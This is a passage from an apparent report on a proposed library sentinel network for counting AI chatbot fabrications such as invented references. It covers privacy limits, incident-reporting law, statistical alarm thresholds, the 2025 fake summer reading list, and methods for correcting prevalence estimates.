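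Falls has suggested that people don't seem to believe librarians who tell them that a record doesn't exist, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*. If the librarian then asks whether they used a chatbot, the user may feel accused. It would be better to ask everyone at the start, "Where did you find this reference?" so that nobody feels singled out. The answers would also show how many genuine items people found with AI, which no library seems to have counted.

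A librarian who resents chatbots may be quick to log a mistyped citation as a fabrication. Nobody has measured this kind of over-reporting, but the network's coordinator could easily check for it by removing the site names from a sample of each library's cases and asking a librarian elsewhere to judge them. If the reviewer agrees with 18 of 20 cases from one library and only 10 of 20 from another, the second library's staff need more training.

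A company that reports on its own chatbot has a motive to underreport failures. Medical device makers are legally required to report harm, but *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes how the FDA let some of them send incomplete, inaccurate and late information. Researchers estimate that this led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. NASA similarly warns that airlines running their own reporting systems may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad.

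An independent custodian would help. NASA does not let its aviation analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline, and a sentinel network could bar employees of AI companies from judging cases. The network could also ask a company to let an outsider read a random sample of its support tickets. MedSun tried something like this when it found that laboratories recorded their calls to manufacturers in log books. With one health system's permission, it had a representative look through the books for unreported problems.

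Some companies will refuse to report their own models' errors. Their help desk staff could still report errors by other companies' models, which the companies have little reason to hide. For example, the founder of Soundslice wrote publicly that ChatGPT was telling people about a Soundslice tablature feature that did not exist.

### Keeping sites in the network

People often stop reporting when nothing seems to come of it. The health workers in Uganda interviewed for *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions* all complained that they received no feedback. One had reported several patients' loss of libido on an HIV drug, saw no effect from the reports and eventually stopped making them. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* describes similar frustration among people whose reports seemed to "disappear". Both studies rely on interviews, so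 they record the reasons people give but don't measure how many more reports feedback would bring.

*Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a review of 30 studies, lists fear of punishment and uncertainty about what to report among the barriers to reporting. A clear case definition should reduce the uncertainty.

Feedback to a reporting site works best if it saves staff some effort. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues suggest giving those who report AI failures something in return, such as pooled data or technical support. Libraries would probably benefit most from a shared list of items that AI models have made up. If one librarian has spent two hours establishing that a journal doesn't exist, a colleague elsewhere could find that out from the list in a minute.

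The list would also raise the counts, because staff would recognise fabrications they used to miss. Staff should therefore record whether they identified each item from the list. Analysts could then leave those cases out and check whether a rise remains.

Paying for good reports, as some of the Ugandan health workers proposed, is riskier. A payment per case would reward a library for finding as many cases as possible. While the open-source project Curl paid for reports of security flaws, it received many worthless ones. A network that wants to pay should offer a flat sum for each complete weekly return, whether it contains 20 cases or none.

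Most of the money would probably go to the centre. The FDA valued the hospitals' annual time on MedSun forms at about $156,000 and put the cost of the whole programme at about $3.5 million, or about 22 times as much. That sum pays for the equivalent of 20 full-time staff, whose work includes recruiting and training hospitals and following up their reports. A network of a dozen libraries would need far fewer people, but somebody would still have to answer the sites' questions and chase missing reports.

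Software can take over some of the work. MedSun lets hospitals upload files from their own systems, and a library could likewise export its weekly question count from its chat or ticket software. This would give every site a denominator and take almost no staff time. Software could also pick out the loan requests coded "Not found as cited", applying the same rule in busy and quiet weeks, though staff would still have to decide which of them are cases.

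Sites should send a report even when they have seen no cases, as polio programmes require of hospitals and clinics. Suppose a library reports 3 cases one week, 2 the next, then nothing for two weeks. If the blank weeks mean zero cases, the average is 1.25 a week. If the person who fills in the form was on holiday, the average can only be calculated from the first two weeks, which gives 2.5. If sites have to enter "0" when they have no cases, the coordinator can tell zero cases from a missing report and telephone any site that sends nothing.

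### What sites may share

The American Library Association's code of ethics protects the confidentiality of the information people ask for as well as the books they borrow. Forty-eight US states have laws on the confidentiality of library records. New York's expressly covers reference queries and interlibrary loan transactions, which are the records a sentinel network would draw on. A library there may disclose them with the user's consent, under a court order or where another law requires it. It may also disclose them as far as its own proper operation requires, but it would be hard to argue that a library needs a research network to operate properly.

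New York's law applies to records that contain names or other personally identifying details, so plain counts should fall outside it. EU and UK data protection law also exempts anonymous information, but replacing a name with a code does not make a record anonymous if somebody could still work out who the person is.

The comment box is probably the greatest risk to users' privacy. A librarian might type, "Nurse at the county jail wants a 2009 article on miscarriage in custody." Even without a name, many people in town could work out who the note is about. A chatbot conversation that a user pastes into a support ticket may also include a medical history.

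NASA needs pilots' written accounts to learn why things went wrong, and its experts remove identifying details from every one. A network that only counts cases can avoid that work by having no comment box, but it may miss a new kind of failure that fits none of its categories. The form should therefore include an "other" category. When a site uses it, the coordinator can call and ask what the model got wrong without asking about the user.

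Small counts can identify people too. If the network reports one confirmed AI failure at a law library in a small city the same week a local judge fines a lawyer for citing an invented case, readers will guess who asked the library for help. Statistical agencies commonly withhold small numbers for this reason. The rules for US Medicare data, for example, forbid publishing counts from 1 to 10.

Readers can sometimes work out a withheld number from the published ones. If the network publishes a total of 12 cases for three law libraries, and counts of 7 and 4 for two of them, the third must have had 1. The network would have to withhold a second figure or publish only the total.

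Under the Medicare rule, a library with 6 cases a week could not publish a typical weekly count, but it could publish a four-week total of 24. The coordinator would still see the weekly numbers and could notice a rise before the four weeks ended. According to the FDA's *MedSun*, the program similarly lets each hospital look up its own reports online, while the public sees lessons and reports that identify neither the hospital nor the patient.

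### The minimum record

The record below is a proposal. It contains only what the network needs to count cases and compare them with the number of contacts.

| Field | Example | Reason for the format |
|---|---|---|
| Week | Week of March 2, 2026 | An exact date could identify a visit |
| Site | Academic library 3 | The coordinator needs the site; the public sees only the type |
| Failure type | Fabricated reference | Fixed list, including "other" |
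| Case level | Probable | Suspected, probable or confirmed |
| AI product | ChatGPT | Only if the user volunteers it; otherwise "unknown" |
| Item number | 0417 | Shows when several people ask for the same invented item |
| On the shared list already? | No | Separates new discoveries from easy recognitions |
| Total contacts that week | 400 | One entry per site, including weeks with no cases |

The record leaves out the user's name, email address, age, course, employer and exact words. It also leaves out the librarian's name, so nobody can use the counts to rank staff.

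The item number replaces the title, because a title can reveal what someone is researching. The coordinator would keep titles in a separate file without the site or the week, and add a title to the shared list only when at least two sites have received a request for the item. Leaving out items that only one person asks for would make the list less useful, but it would protect the users who are easiest to identify.

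The network needs age bands and purposes for weighting. It should collect them as quarterly totals, one set for all contacts and one for all cases, rather than attach them to individual records. A record such as "One student aged 18 to 24, week of March 2, confirmed" would reveal far more about a user than a total such as "31 of this quarter's 70 cases came from students."

Each site should keep its own notes for a short fixed period, perhaps three months, so that a reviewer can check a case if needed. It should then delete them, since a court can order a library to hand over only what it still has.

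### What the law already requires

This reporting would not replace a legal duty, because current AI incident laws cover much graver events and apply mainly to the companies that make the models. In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026.

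The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. This duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems. The date matters little to a library, because a general chatbot that recommends articles is not normally a high-risk system.

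The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm that a system causes indirectly. An invented article doesn't qualify by itself, but it could lead to a serious incident if a doctor relied on it and a patient was seriously harmed as a result. The provider would then have to report the incident, and a hospital librarian might be one of the few people able to tell the provider that the article doesn't exist.

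California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single event.

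The public can report critical safety incidents to the same office, so a librarian could in principle use the channel, but even the doctor and patient case would probably not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

Gailmard and colleagues favour this division. They would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and collect lesser harms through voluntary reports, partly because broad duties can overwhelm an agency with poor data. A sentinel network would supply some of those voluntary reports. Legally requiring libraries to report every fabricated reference would not necessarily produce better counts, since American hospitals under-reported device problems despite a legal duty to report them.

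Sites need a rule for the rare contact that involves serious harm. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the responsible agencies along with the reporter's identity, and tells pilots so in advance. A hospital librarian who learns that an invented study has led to a patient's injury should likewise report it through the hospital's incident procedure. Staff should know before they join the network that its promise of anonymity does not cover such a report.

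## Detecting an unusual rise in reports

A library that usually logs 4 suspected cases a week will sometimes log 8 even though nothing has changed. Health agencies have the same problem with weekly disease counts, and a sentinel network could copy their procedure. Each week, the coordinator divides the suspected cases from every site by all contacts and compares this rate with the baseline, the rate expected if nothing has changed. If the rate reaches a threshold fixed in advance, a person investigates. Suspected cases work better here than confirmed ones because they are available the same week.

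### Working out what to expect

The expected number depends on how busy the site is:

expected cases = contacts this week × usual share of cases in comparable weeks

If 1 percent of contacts are usually cases, a week with 400 contacts should bring 4 cases, a busy week with 900 should bring 9, and a holiday week with 100 should bring 1.

At a university, both the number and the kind of questions change over the year. Students probably ask for more full texts just before essays are due than in August. The coordinator should therefore compare the third week of term with the third week of earlier terms, even if the dates differ, and treat holidays separately.

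*Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014), a guide to the software used at Germany's public health institute, describes several methods for calculating a baseline. The simplest takes the average of the previous seven periods and raises an alarm if the new count is too many standard deviations above it. A new network could use this method from its eighth week. However, the method ignores seasons, so the start of the autumn term could cause an alarm every year. A large rise also inflates the averages calculated soon after it. After contaminated sprouts caused a salmonella outbreak in Germany in 2011, the threshold was so high that the method would have missed a smaller outbreak.

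The Farrington method, which Salmon and colleagues call the method of choice at European public health institutes, compares the current count with counts from the same time of year in earlier years. With five years of data and a window of three weeks on either side of the date, it has 35 weeks for comparison (5 × 7). It also allows for a long-term trend. A library network would need several years of records before it could switch to this method.

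If fabricated references increase a little every month, a trend-adjusted baseline increases with them and no week looks unusual. A network should therefore also compare its counts with a fixed baseline, such as its first full year.

### Sudden jumps and slow drifts

If cases arrive independently at an average of μ a week, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing c or more cases in a week is then:

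P(c or more) = 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^(c−1)/(c−1)!)

The threshold is the smallest c for which this chance is below a chosen limit, here 0.3 percent. With a baseline of 4, the chance of 10 or more cases is 0.81 percent and the chance of 11 or more is 0.28 percent, so the threshold is 11. With a baseline of 9, the threshold is 19.

This test is better at detecting a sudden jump than a small, sustained rise. If the average triples from 4 to 12 for a single week, the count has a 65 percent chance of reaching 11. But if the average rises from 4 to 6 and stays there, only about 4 percent of weeks will reach 11, and the first alarm will come after about 23 weeks on average.

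A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, suits a slow drift better because it adds up small excesses from week to week:

S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + cases this week − k)

The coordinator investigates when S reaches a limit, h. The value k lies between the normal average, μ₀, and the raised average that the network wants to detect, μ₁. The standard choice for Poisson counts is:

k = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ (ln μ₁ − ln μ₀)

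For a rise from 4 to 6, this gives 4.9, which rounds to 5. Suppose h is 10 and a library logs 6, 5, 7, 8, 6, 7 and 7 cases over seven weeks. The weekly values of S are then 1, 1, 3, 6, 7, 9 and 11. S passes 10 in the seventh week and triggers the alarm, although no single week came near 11 cases.

| | Average jumps to 12 for one week | Average rises to 6 and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly threshold of 11 | 65% chance of an alarm that week | Alarm after about 23 weeks on average |
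| CUSUM with k = 5 and h = 10, starting from 0 | 23% chance of an alarm that week | Alarm after about 10 weeks on average |

The comparison is fair because, at a baseline of 4, each test gives a false alarm about once every 350 to 400 weeks. A network could run both tests and accept more false alarms.

A steep fall in reports also warrants a phone call. The models may have improved, but staff may also have become too busy to check for failures.

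### Reducing false alarms

Fifty sites produce 2,600 weekly counts a year. Each count has a 0.28 percent chance of raising a false alarm, or once in 350 weeks for a single site, so the coordinator can expect about 7 false alarms a year from the weekly threshold alone (2,600 × 0.0028).

Real counts would probably produce more false alarms, because cases don't arrive independently. One lecturer who hands out a reading list with invented titles can send a dozen students to the same desk. Epidemiologists call the extra variation overdispersion, and the Farrington method allows for it. Suppose the average is still 4 but the variance is 8, twice what the Poisson distribution implies. Then 2.9 percent of weeks would have 11 or more cases under the negative binomial distribution, a common model for such counts. The network would get about 75 false alarms a year and would have to raise the threshold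 to 16 cases to bring them back below 8 a year.

Pooling sites helps in two ways, since there are fewer tests and chance variation is smaller relative to a larger count. The figures below assume a baseline of 4 cases per site, Poisson variation and a 0.3 percent limit:

| What the coordinator tests each week | Expected cases per test | Threshold | Rise needed | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
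| 50 separate sites | 4 | 11 | 175% | 7 |
| 5 groups of 10 sites | 40 | about 60 | about 50% | fewer than 1 |
| All 50 sites together | 200 | about 240 | about 20% | about 1 every 7 years |

Pooling can hide a local problem, though. If cases at one library rise from 4 to 20, the network's total rises only from 200 to 216. The coordinator should therefore keep testing individual sites as well as the pools, perhaps with a higher threshold for each site.

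The item numbers on the records can reveal a common source even if the total hardly changes. Suppose the network logs 200 requests a week and each is equally likely to be for any of 100,000 invented titles. Two requests would match by chance about 10 times a year, but three would match less than once a century. An alarm for any new title that turns up at three sites in a week would therefore rarely go off by chance. Chatbots probably repeat some invented titles far more often than others, though, so chance matches would be more common than this. Invented titles that have circulated for a long time, such as the phantom article on scientific writing that hundreds of papers cite, need their own baseline.

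Investigators should first look for ordinary explanations for an alarm. A site may have sent two weeks of cases in one report, hired a new librarian or started asking where readers found their references. If the site finds no such cause, investigators can check whether the cases share a title, a subject, an AI product or a source.

### What telephone health lines have achieved

Telephone health lines are the closest parallel to a library desk, because people call on their own initiative to describe a problem that nobody has confirmed. England began using them for surveillance in 1999, when a pilot in one region tracked "cold or flu" calls to NHS Direct. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes how weekly totals came by fax and somebody typed them into a spreadsheet. The calls rose before laboratory reports of influenza did, which persuaded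 officials to continue.

The service now covers more than 200,000 patient contacts a day from six sources, including family doctors and emergency departments. Staff track over 140 indicators and review more than 50 statistical alarms each working day. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of alarms that lead to public health action at about 0.8 percent. At that rate, 50 alarms a day would lead to about two actions in a five-day week.

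When NHS 111 replaced NHS Direct in 2013, the team had to adjust its baselines, although both services answered similar calls. A library that changes its chat software or merges two desks would have to do the same.

*Developing influenza and respiratory syncytial virus activity thresholds for syndromic surveillance* (Harcourt, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) compares NHS 111 calls with other surveillance systems. In the winter of 2017–18, cold and flu calls crossed their epidemic threshold three weeks before any of the other systems crossed theirs. The team measured these calls as a percentage of all calls and ignored any breach shorter than three days. Some of the early rise may have come from another virus with similar symptoms, so the lead for influenza itself may have been shorter than three weeks.

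The most striking success comes from a retrospective analysis. In Skellefteå, a Swedish municipality of about 72,000 people, a parasite in the drinking water made an estimated 18,500 people ill in early 2011. On April 19, officials told residents to boil their water. In *Early outbreak detection by linking health advice line calls*, Bjelkmar, Hansen and colleagues (2017) analyzed past calls to the national nurse line and found that they would have triggered alarms on six consecutive days from December 30, 2010. They estimate that there would have been about 2,300 cases if officials had acted on the calls and nobody had fallen ill after January.

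Bjelkmar and colleagues compared people served by one water treatment plant with everyone else in the municipality. They set the threshold for each area using only calls from outside it, so a long outbreak couldn't raise the threshold used to detect it. But they knew what they were looking for, and officials working in real time would also have had to deal with false alarms. High norovirus activity that winter could have explained the calls without any problem in the water.

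*Influenza surveillance systems using traditional and alternative sources of data* (Hammond, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 57 studies, four of them on telephone lines. Their results differed on whether calls gave earlier warning than doctors' reports and on how closely the two matched. Two Canadian studies were favourable. A Swedish study found a strong correlation but concluded that the line was too inconsistent for early warning. In the fourth, emergency calls peaked a week early but correlated only weakly with influenza.

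Local outbreaks are harder to detect. In 2006, Cooper and colleagues tested whether NHS Direct calls could have revealed an outbreak of cryptosporidiosis, a parasitic infection that causes diarrhoea. According to Meckawy, Stuckler and colleagues' summary in *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* (2022), the chance of early detection would have reached one in two only if nine-tenths of the patients had called. Colón-González and colleagues added simulated outbreaks to real English data and found that the system would probably miss a waterborne outbreak that made fewer than 1,000 people ill.

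Their simulations also show how much adding sites can improve detection. In one area, only 7 percent of the out-of-hours doctors' services were reporting, and their data were enough to detect 5 percent of the smallest simulated outbreaks. With every service reporting, the share detected rose to 93 percent.

A library network would probably be just as poor as a health line at spotting small local rises from counts alone. But readers who ask for an invented book give its title, so the network could link related requests more easily than a health line can link calls about diarrhoea to a particular outbreak.

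### When publicity causes the rise

In the summer of 2015, tests found small amounts of *Cryptosporidium*, the parasite that causes cryptosporidiosis, in water from a treatment works in North West England. On August 6, the authorities told about 300,000 households in Lancashire and Blackpool to boil their drinking water. The news media covered the story heavily, and residents were told to seek medical advice if they had symptoms.

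Elliot, Hughes and colleagues (2016), in *The potential impact of media reporting in syndromic surveillance*, compared the month of the notice with the month before:

| Measure | Month before | During the notice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' consultations for gastroenteritis, both areas, per 100,000 people a day | 13.49 | 16.84 | +25% |
| Doctors' consultations for diarrhoea, both areas, per 100,000 people a day | 8.33 | 10.71 | +29% |
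| Diarrhoea as a share of NHS 111 calls, Blackpool | 2.1% | 3.6% | +72% |
| Diarrhoea as a share of NHS 111 calls, Lancashire | 1.6% | 2.6% | +61% |

Elliot and colleagues conclude that publicity, rather than infection, very probably caused the rise, as people who would normally have stayed at home with an upset stomach called or saw a doctor instead. Investigators could not link any laboratory-confirmed case to the water. Doctors ordered 264 tests a week for the parasite at the peak, compared with 155 before, but few of the extra tests were positive. Confirmed infections in Blackpool did increase at the end of August, but they were also increasing across England. The pattern still looked like a real outbreak because diarrhoea increased but vomiting did not, as one would expect with this parasite, and two neighbouring areas without a notice saw no significant rise.

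A television report about invented books could have the same effect on libraries. Readers who had given up on finding a title might ask a librarian, and librarians might check more carefully. Dividing the number of reports by the number of all contacts would not remove the effect. It did not in Blackpool, where diarrhoea accounted for a larger share of all calls.

The coordinator could check, as the English investigators did, how many of the extra suspected cases hold up under closer review. If suspected cases rise from 40 to 60 a week but the number that staff can classify as probable or confirmed stays at 15, publicity is the likely cause. The check fails if publicity leads readers to report real fabrications they would otherwise have discarded, because staff would classify these as probable or confirmed too. Keeping a dated list of news stories about AI errors would also help, because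 the coordinator could then compare reports from places that a story reached with reports from places it did not. This comparison is impossible for a story that reached the whole country.

### The summer reading list of May 2025

The 2025 newspaper reading list behind some of Eddie Kristan's requests makes a good test case because its source and date are known. The Philadelphia Inquirer printed it on Thursday, May 15, in a 56-page summer supplement, and the Chicago Sun-Times ran it in a section dated Sunday, May 18. Only 5 of the 15 recommended books existed, according to KPBS's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). The other ten were invented titles credited to real authors, such as "Tidewater Dreams" by Isabel Allende and "The Rainmakers" by Percival Everett.

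A freelance writer had used AI to help put the supplement together in February for King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers. The writer had not checked the titles.

The network would probably not have been the first to notice. A return for the week ending May 18 would have reached the coordinator on Monday, May 19, at the earliest. By Tuesday, 404 Media had broken the story in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, and King Features had acknowledged the use of AI. Staff might also have been slow to suspect that a new novel attributed to a famous author didn't exist, since a library's catalogue may not yet list a book that has just come out.

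Kristan told 404 Media that patrons kept asking for the same invented titles over the summer. No library seems to have published a count, so the size of the rise is unknown.

Suppose ten public libraries in the two cities each had a baseline of 4 cases a week and received 3 more requests because of the list. Each would log about 7, well below the threshold of 11, but together they would log about 70, above the pooled threshold of about 60. Matching requests by title would be more sensitive still, because three requests for "Nightshade Market" at three different libraries would be enough for an alarm. The readers could also have told staff that they saw the book in the newspaper.

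Matching would have to allow for small differences. Canton Public Library's *What to Do with Fake Book Recommendations?* lists the titles the newspapers printed, but gives the nonexistent novel attributed to Andy Weir as "The Lost Algorithm" instead of "The Last Algorithm". A program that accepted only exact matches would treat these as two books.

The network could also have helped establish how far the list had spread. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) reports that King Features said a "handful" of publications had used the supplement. Two days later, *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reported the company's statement that only the Sun-Times and the Inquirer had used it. Early requests from newspaper readers in a third city would have suggested that another paper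 had printed the list. After May 20, photographs of the list on social media and news reports about it could have prompted requests anywhere.

Both newspapers removed the supplement from their digital editions, and the story became national news within a week. Journalists may never notice an invented title in a lecturer's handout or on a small website. If several libraries each received one odd request because of it, they could discover the common source only by comparing their requests.

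### How a worse model would look

If a model update made fabrications more common, libraries would receive more requests for invented titles. Users ask about different subjects, so most of these titles would differ, and requests would increase at university, medical and public libraries alike.

Suppose the update raises the average at all 50 sites from 4 cases a week to 5. The chance of any one site reaching 11 cases is still only 1.4 percent, so in about half of all weeks no site would raise an alarm. The network would average 250 cases a week and have roughly a 70 percent chance of passing the pooled threshold of about 240 in any given week. If the company released the update gradually, cases would also rise gradually, and a CUSUM of the pooled count would suit that pattern better than a weekly threshold.

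| | One printed source | A worse model | News coverage of AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | The same few | Mostly different | Mostly different, apart from any in the story |
| Sites affected | Those whose readers saw the source | All types of site | Wherever the story reached |
| Start | Publication date | Release date, or gradually after it | Date of the story |
| Share of suspected cases that survive checking | Steady or higher | Steady or higher | Probably lower |

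These patterns are predictions, and two causes can coincide. A widely reported update could increase both the errors and the attention people pay to them. Comparing AI products would help separate the two, much as comparing water supplies helped in Skellefteå. If the number of cases in which readers name ChatGPT rises from 60 to 90 a week, while the number in which they name other chatbots stays at 40, general publicity about AI errors is unlikely to explain the rise. But more people may have started using ChatGPT, and the comparison would leave out readers who can't name the chatbot they used.

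## Estimating how common the failures are

Once a network has detected a rise, people will ask how common the failures are. They could mean the share of a site's contacts that are cases, the number of people who received a false answer, or the number of failures per model output.

Suppose that in one month chatbots give a town's residents 20,000 references, of which 1,000 don't exist, and that each of the 1,000 goes to a different person. Ten of those people ask the town library about theirs, and the library recognises all ten as cases. If the library answers 500 questions that month, cases make up 2 percent of them. The library can observe that share, but not the number of people affected (1,000) or the chatbots' failure rate (5 percent).

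Published figures differ widely for the same reason. Yin cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9 to 91.4 percent of model-generated citations were fabricated. In the papers and preprints that Yin audited, about 0.2 to 1.9 percent of citations were fabricated in August 2025. Authors discard some of the citations a model generates, and many references in a paper never came from a model.

### Correcting for wrong flags

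Staff flag some genuine requests and miss some cases, so the share of requests they flag is a poor estimate of the share that are cases. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the standard correction. Flags come partly from true cases and partly from false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

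Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, staff flagged 65 of 1,000 requests, or 6.5 percent, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. The formula gives (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 2 percent, which is correct. But the network would have to know both error rates, and a small mistake in the specificity changes the answer a great deal:

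| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated true share when staff flag 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 94% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 93% | −0.7% |
| 60% | 95% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 1.8% |

Lowering the specificity by one percentage point cuts the estimate by two-thirds. Lowering it by two makes the estimate negative, because a specificity of 93 percent would produce more false alarms than there were flags. Sensitivity matters less here because it affects only the 20 true cases, while specificity affects the other 980 requests.

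A network would struggle to measure its specificity this precisely. If staff check 200 requests known to be genuine and leave 190 unflagged, the measured specificity is 95 percent, but the true value could plausibly be from 91 to 97 percent. At 97 percent, the estimated share of cases would be 4.5 percent, and at 93.5 percent it would be zero.

False alarms inflate the estimate more when failures are rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes an automatic labeller that catches 90 percent of forbidden content and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. If 0.1 percent of all content is forbidden, it will flag 0.19 percent, nearly twice the true share.

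Researchers ran into this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 a team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 (1.5 percent) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county's population, the team reported that 2.5 to 4.2 percent of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of recorded cases. But in earlier trials, the test had come out positive for 2 of 401 samples known to be negative. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent, which would account for all 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, allowed for this uncertainty and estimated that between 0 and 1.8 percent of residents had been infected.

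Gelman and Carpenter also allowed for a test's accuracy to vary between settings. Only three trials had measured the sensitivity of the test used in Santa Clara, so at first they could not rule out that it had missed most infections there, and the upper limit of their estimated infection rate rose to 16 percent. They got a usable range, 0.1 to 2.1 percent, by assuming that error rates vary little between settings. A network that measured sensitivity at three libraries and applied the result to thirty would need the same assumption, which is less plausible for librarians than for a laboratory test.

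The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how informative the flags are. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this number is small. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 1.3 points when the denominator is 0.75 and by 5 points when it is 0.2.

HalRef, one of the citation checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested, flagged 24 of the 33 faulty references (73 percent) and 53 of the 71 genuine ones (75 percent). These rates are so close that no formula could recover the share of faulty references from HalRef's flags.

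A check that flags nothing is also no help in estimating how common failures are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker for AI agents that handle transactions. The checker caught about a fifth of the known defects, and on one set of conversations it raised no flags, so the formula had no count to correct. Similarly, a library whose staff have never heard of fabricated references may report zero cases for months, but that wouldn't show that it receives none.

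If a network also weights its figures to match the mix of AI users, it should first correct for wrong flags within each group, since error rates may differ between groups.

### Multiplying up from recorded cases

The corrected share describes only people who contacted a site. To estimate how many failures occurred in the whole catchment, an analyst can divide the recorded cases by the chance of each step that leads to a record:

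failures = recorded cases ÷ (contact chance × recognition chance × recording chance)

Suppose a library records 40 cases of fabricated references in a year. Suppose also that 2 percent of the local people who receive a fabricated reference ask the library about it, and that staff recognise 60 percent of these requests and record half of those they recognise. The 40 cases then imply about 6,700 failures (40 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5)), counting one failure per person. If 0.5 percent ask the library instead, the same 40 cases imply about 26,700 failures.

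The library can measure how often staff recognize failures by planting fabrications, and how often they record the failures they recognize by searching its saved emails for cases they noticed but never logged. It can't use its own records to measure how often people who encounter failures contact the library, because people who never ask don't appear in those records.

*Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives a worked example in which 90 percent of infections cause symptoms, 60 percent of people with symptoms see a doctor, and 55 percent of those visits lead to a report. The multiplier, or the number of infections per report, is therefore about 3.4.

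The published salmonella multipliers that Gibbons and colleagues collected ranged from 0.4 in Iceland, which would mean more reports than infections, to 2,083 in Portugal. Estimates for the United Kingdom ranged from 3.2 to 40, depending on the method. The highest came from a model that corrected separately for every step, and Gibbons and colleagues suggest that such models may count some missing cases twice. They advise against using a multiplier from another country or disease. A public library in Leeds should likewise be wary of using a multiplier measured at a university in Michigan.

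Tam, Rodrigues and colleagues measured multipliers for stomach bugs directly in *Longitudinal study of infectious intestinal disease in the UK (IID2 study)*. They recruited 6,836 people through 88 doctors' practices in 2008 and 2009. Participants reported every week whether they had had diarrhoea or vomiting, and those who had were asked for a stool sample. The researchers then compared the results with doctors' records and national statistics. For every case in the national statistics, there were 10 visits to a doctor and 147 cases in the community. They estimated that the United Kingdom had about 17 million cases a year.

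The ratio varied enormously between infections:

| Infection | Community cases per reported case | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Salmonella | 4.7 | 1.2 to 18.2 |
| Campylobacter | 9.3 | 6.0 to 14.4 |
| Norovirus | 288 | 239 to 346 |
| *Clostridium perfringens* | 2,519 | 891 to 7,179 |

About one in three people with salmonella saw a doctor, compared with one in 23 with norovirus. The share of people who seek help probably also varies by type of AI failure, so using a single multiplier to estimate total failures from reported ones would be misleading whenever the mix of failures changed.

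Even this careful study had weak points. Only 9 percent of the people invited took part. The researchers found just 3 cases of salmonella in the community, so the interval is wide. If they had included people whose symptoms they could not fully document, the overall rate would have nearly doubled.

### Measuring the contact chance with a survey

A network could follow a group of AI users in the same way. It might recruit several thousand local chatbot users and ask them to forward any references a chatbot gave them each week. Librarians would check whether the works existed, since participants can't report a fabrication they haven't noticed. Participants would also report whether they had asked a library about any of the references. If 200 people received a fabricated reference and 4 of them asked a site in the network, the contact chance would be 2 percent.

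The librarians would have to withhold their findings from participants for a few weeks, because a participant who learns that an article doesn't exist has no reason to ask a library for it. Withholding them may be unacceptable if the reference concerns someone's medical treatment, so the study would need exceptions, which would make the estimate less reliable.

A one-off telephone survey would be much cheaper, but IID2 gives reason to distrust it. Viviani, van der Es and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the Incidence of Acute Infectious Intestinal Disease in the Community*, report what happened when interviewers telephoned more than 14,000 people during the same period and used the same definition of illness:

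| Method | Cases per 1,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| Weekly reports over up to a year | 274 |
| Telephone, illness in the past 28 days | 533 |
| Telephone, illness in the past 7 days | 1,530 |

People may remember an illness as more recent than it was, and those who have just been ill may be more eager to take part. The weekly reports may also be somewhat low, because participants tire of sending them. But if a telephone survey made fabricated references look five times as common as they are, the estimated contact chance would be a fifth of its true value, and the network would overestimate failures fivefold.

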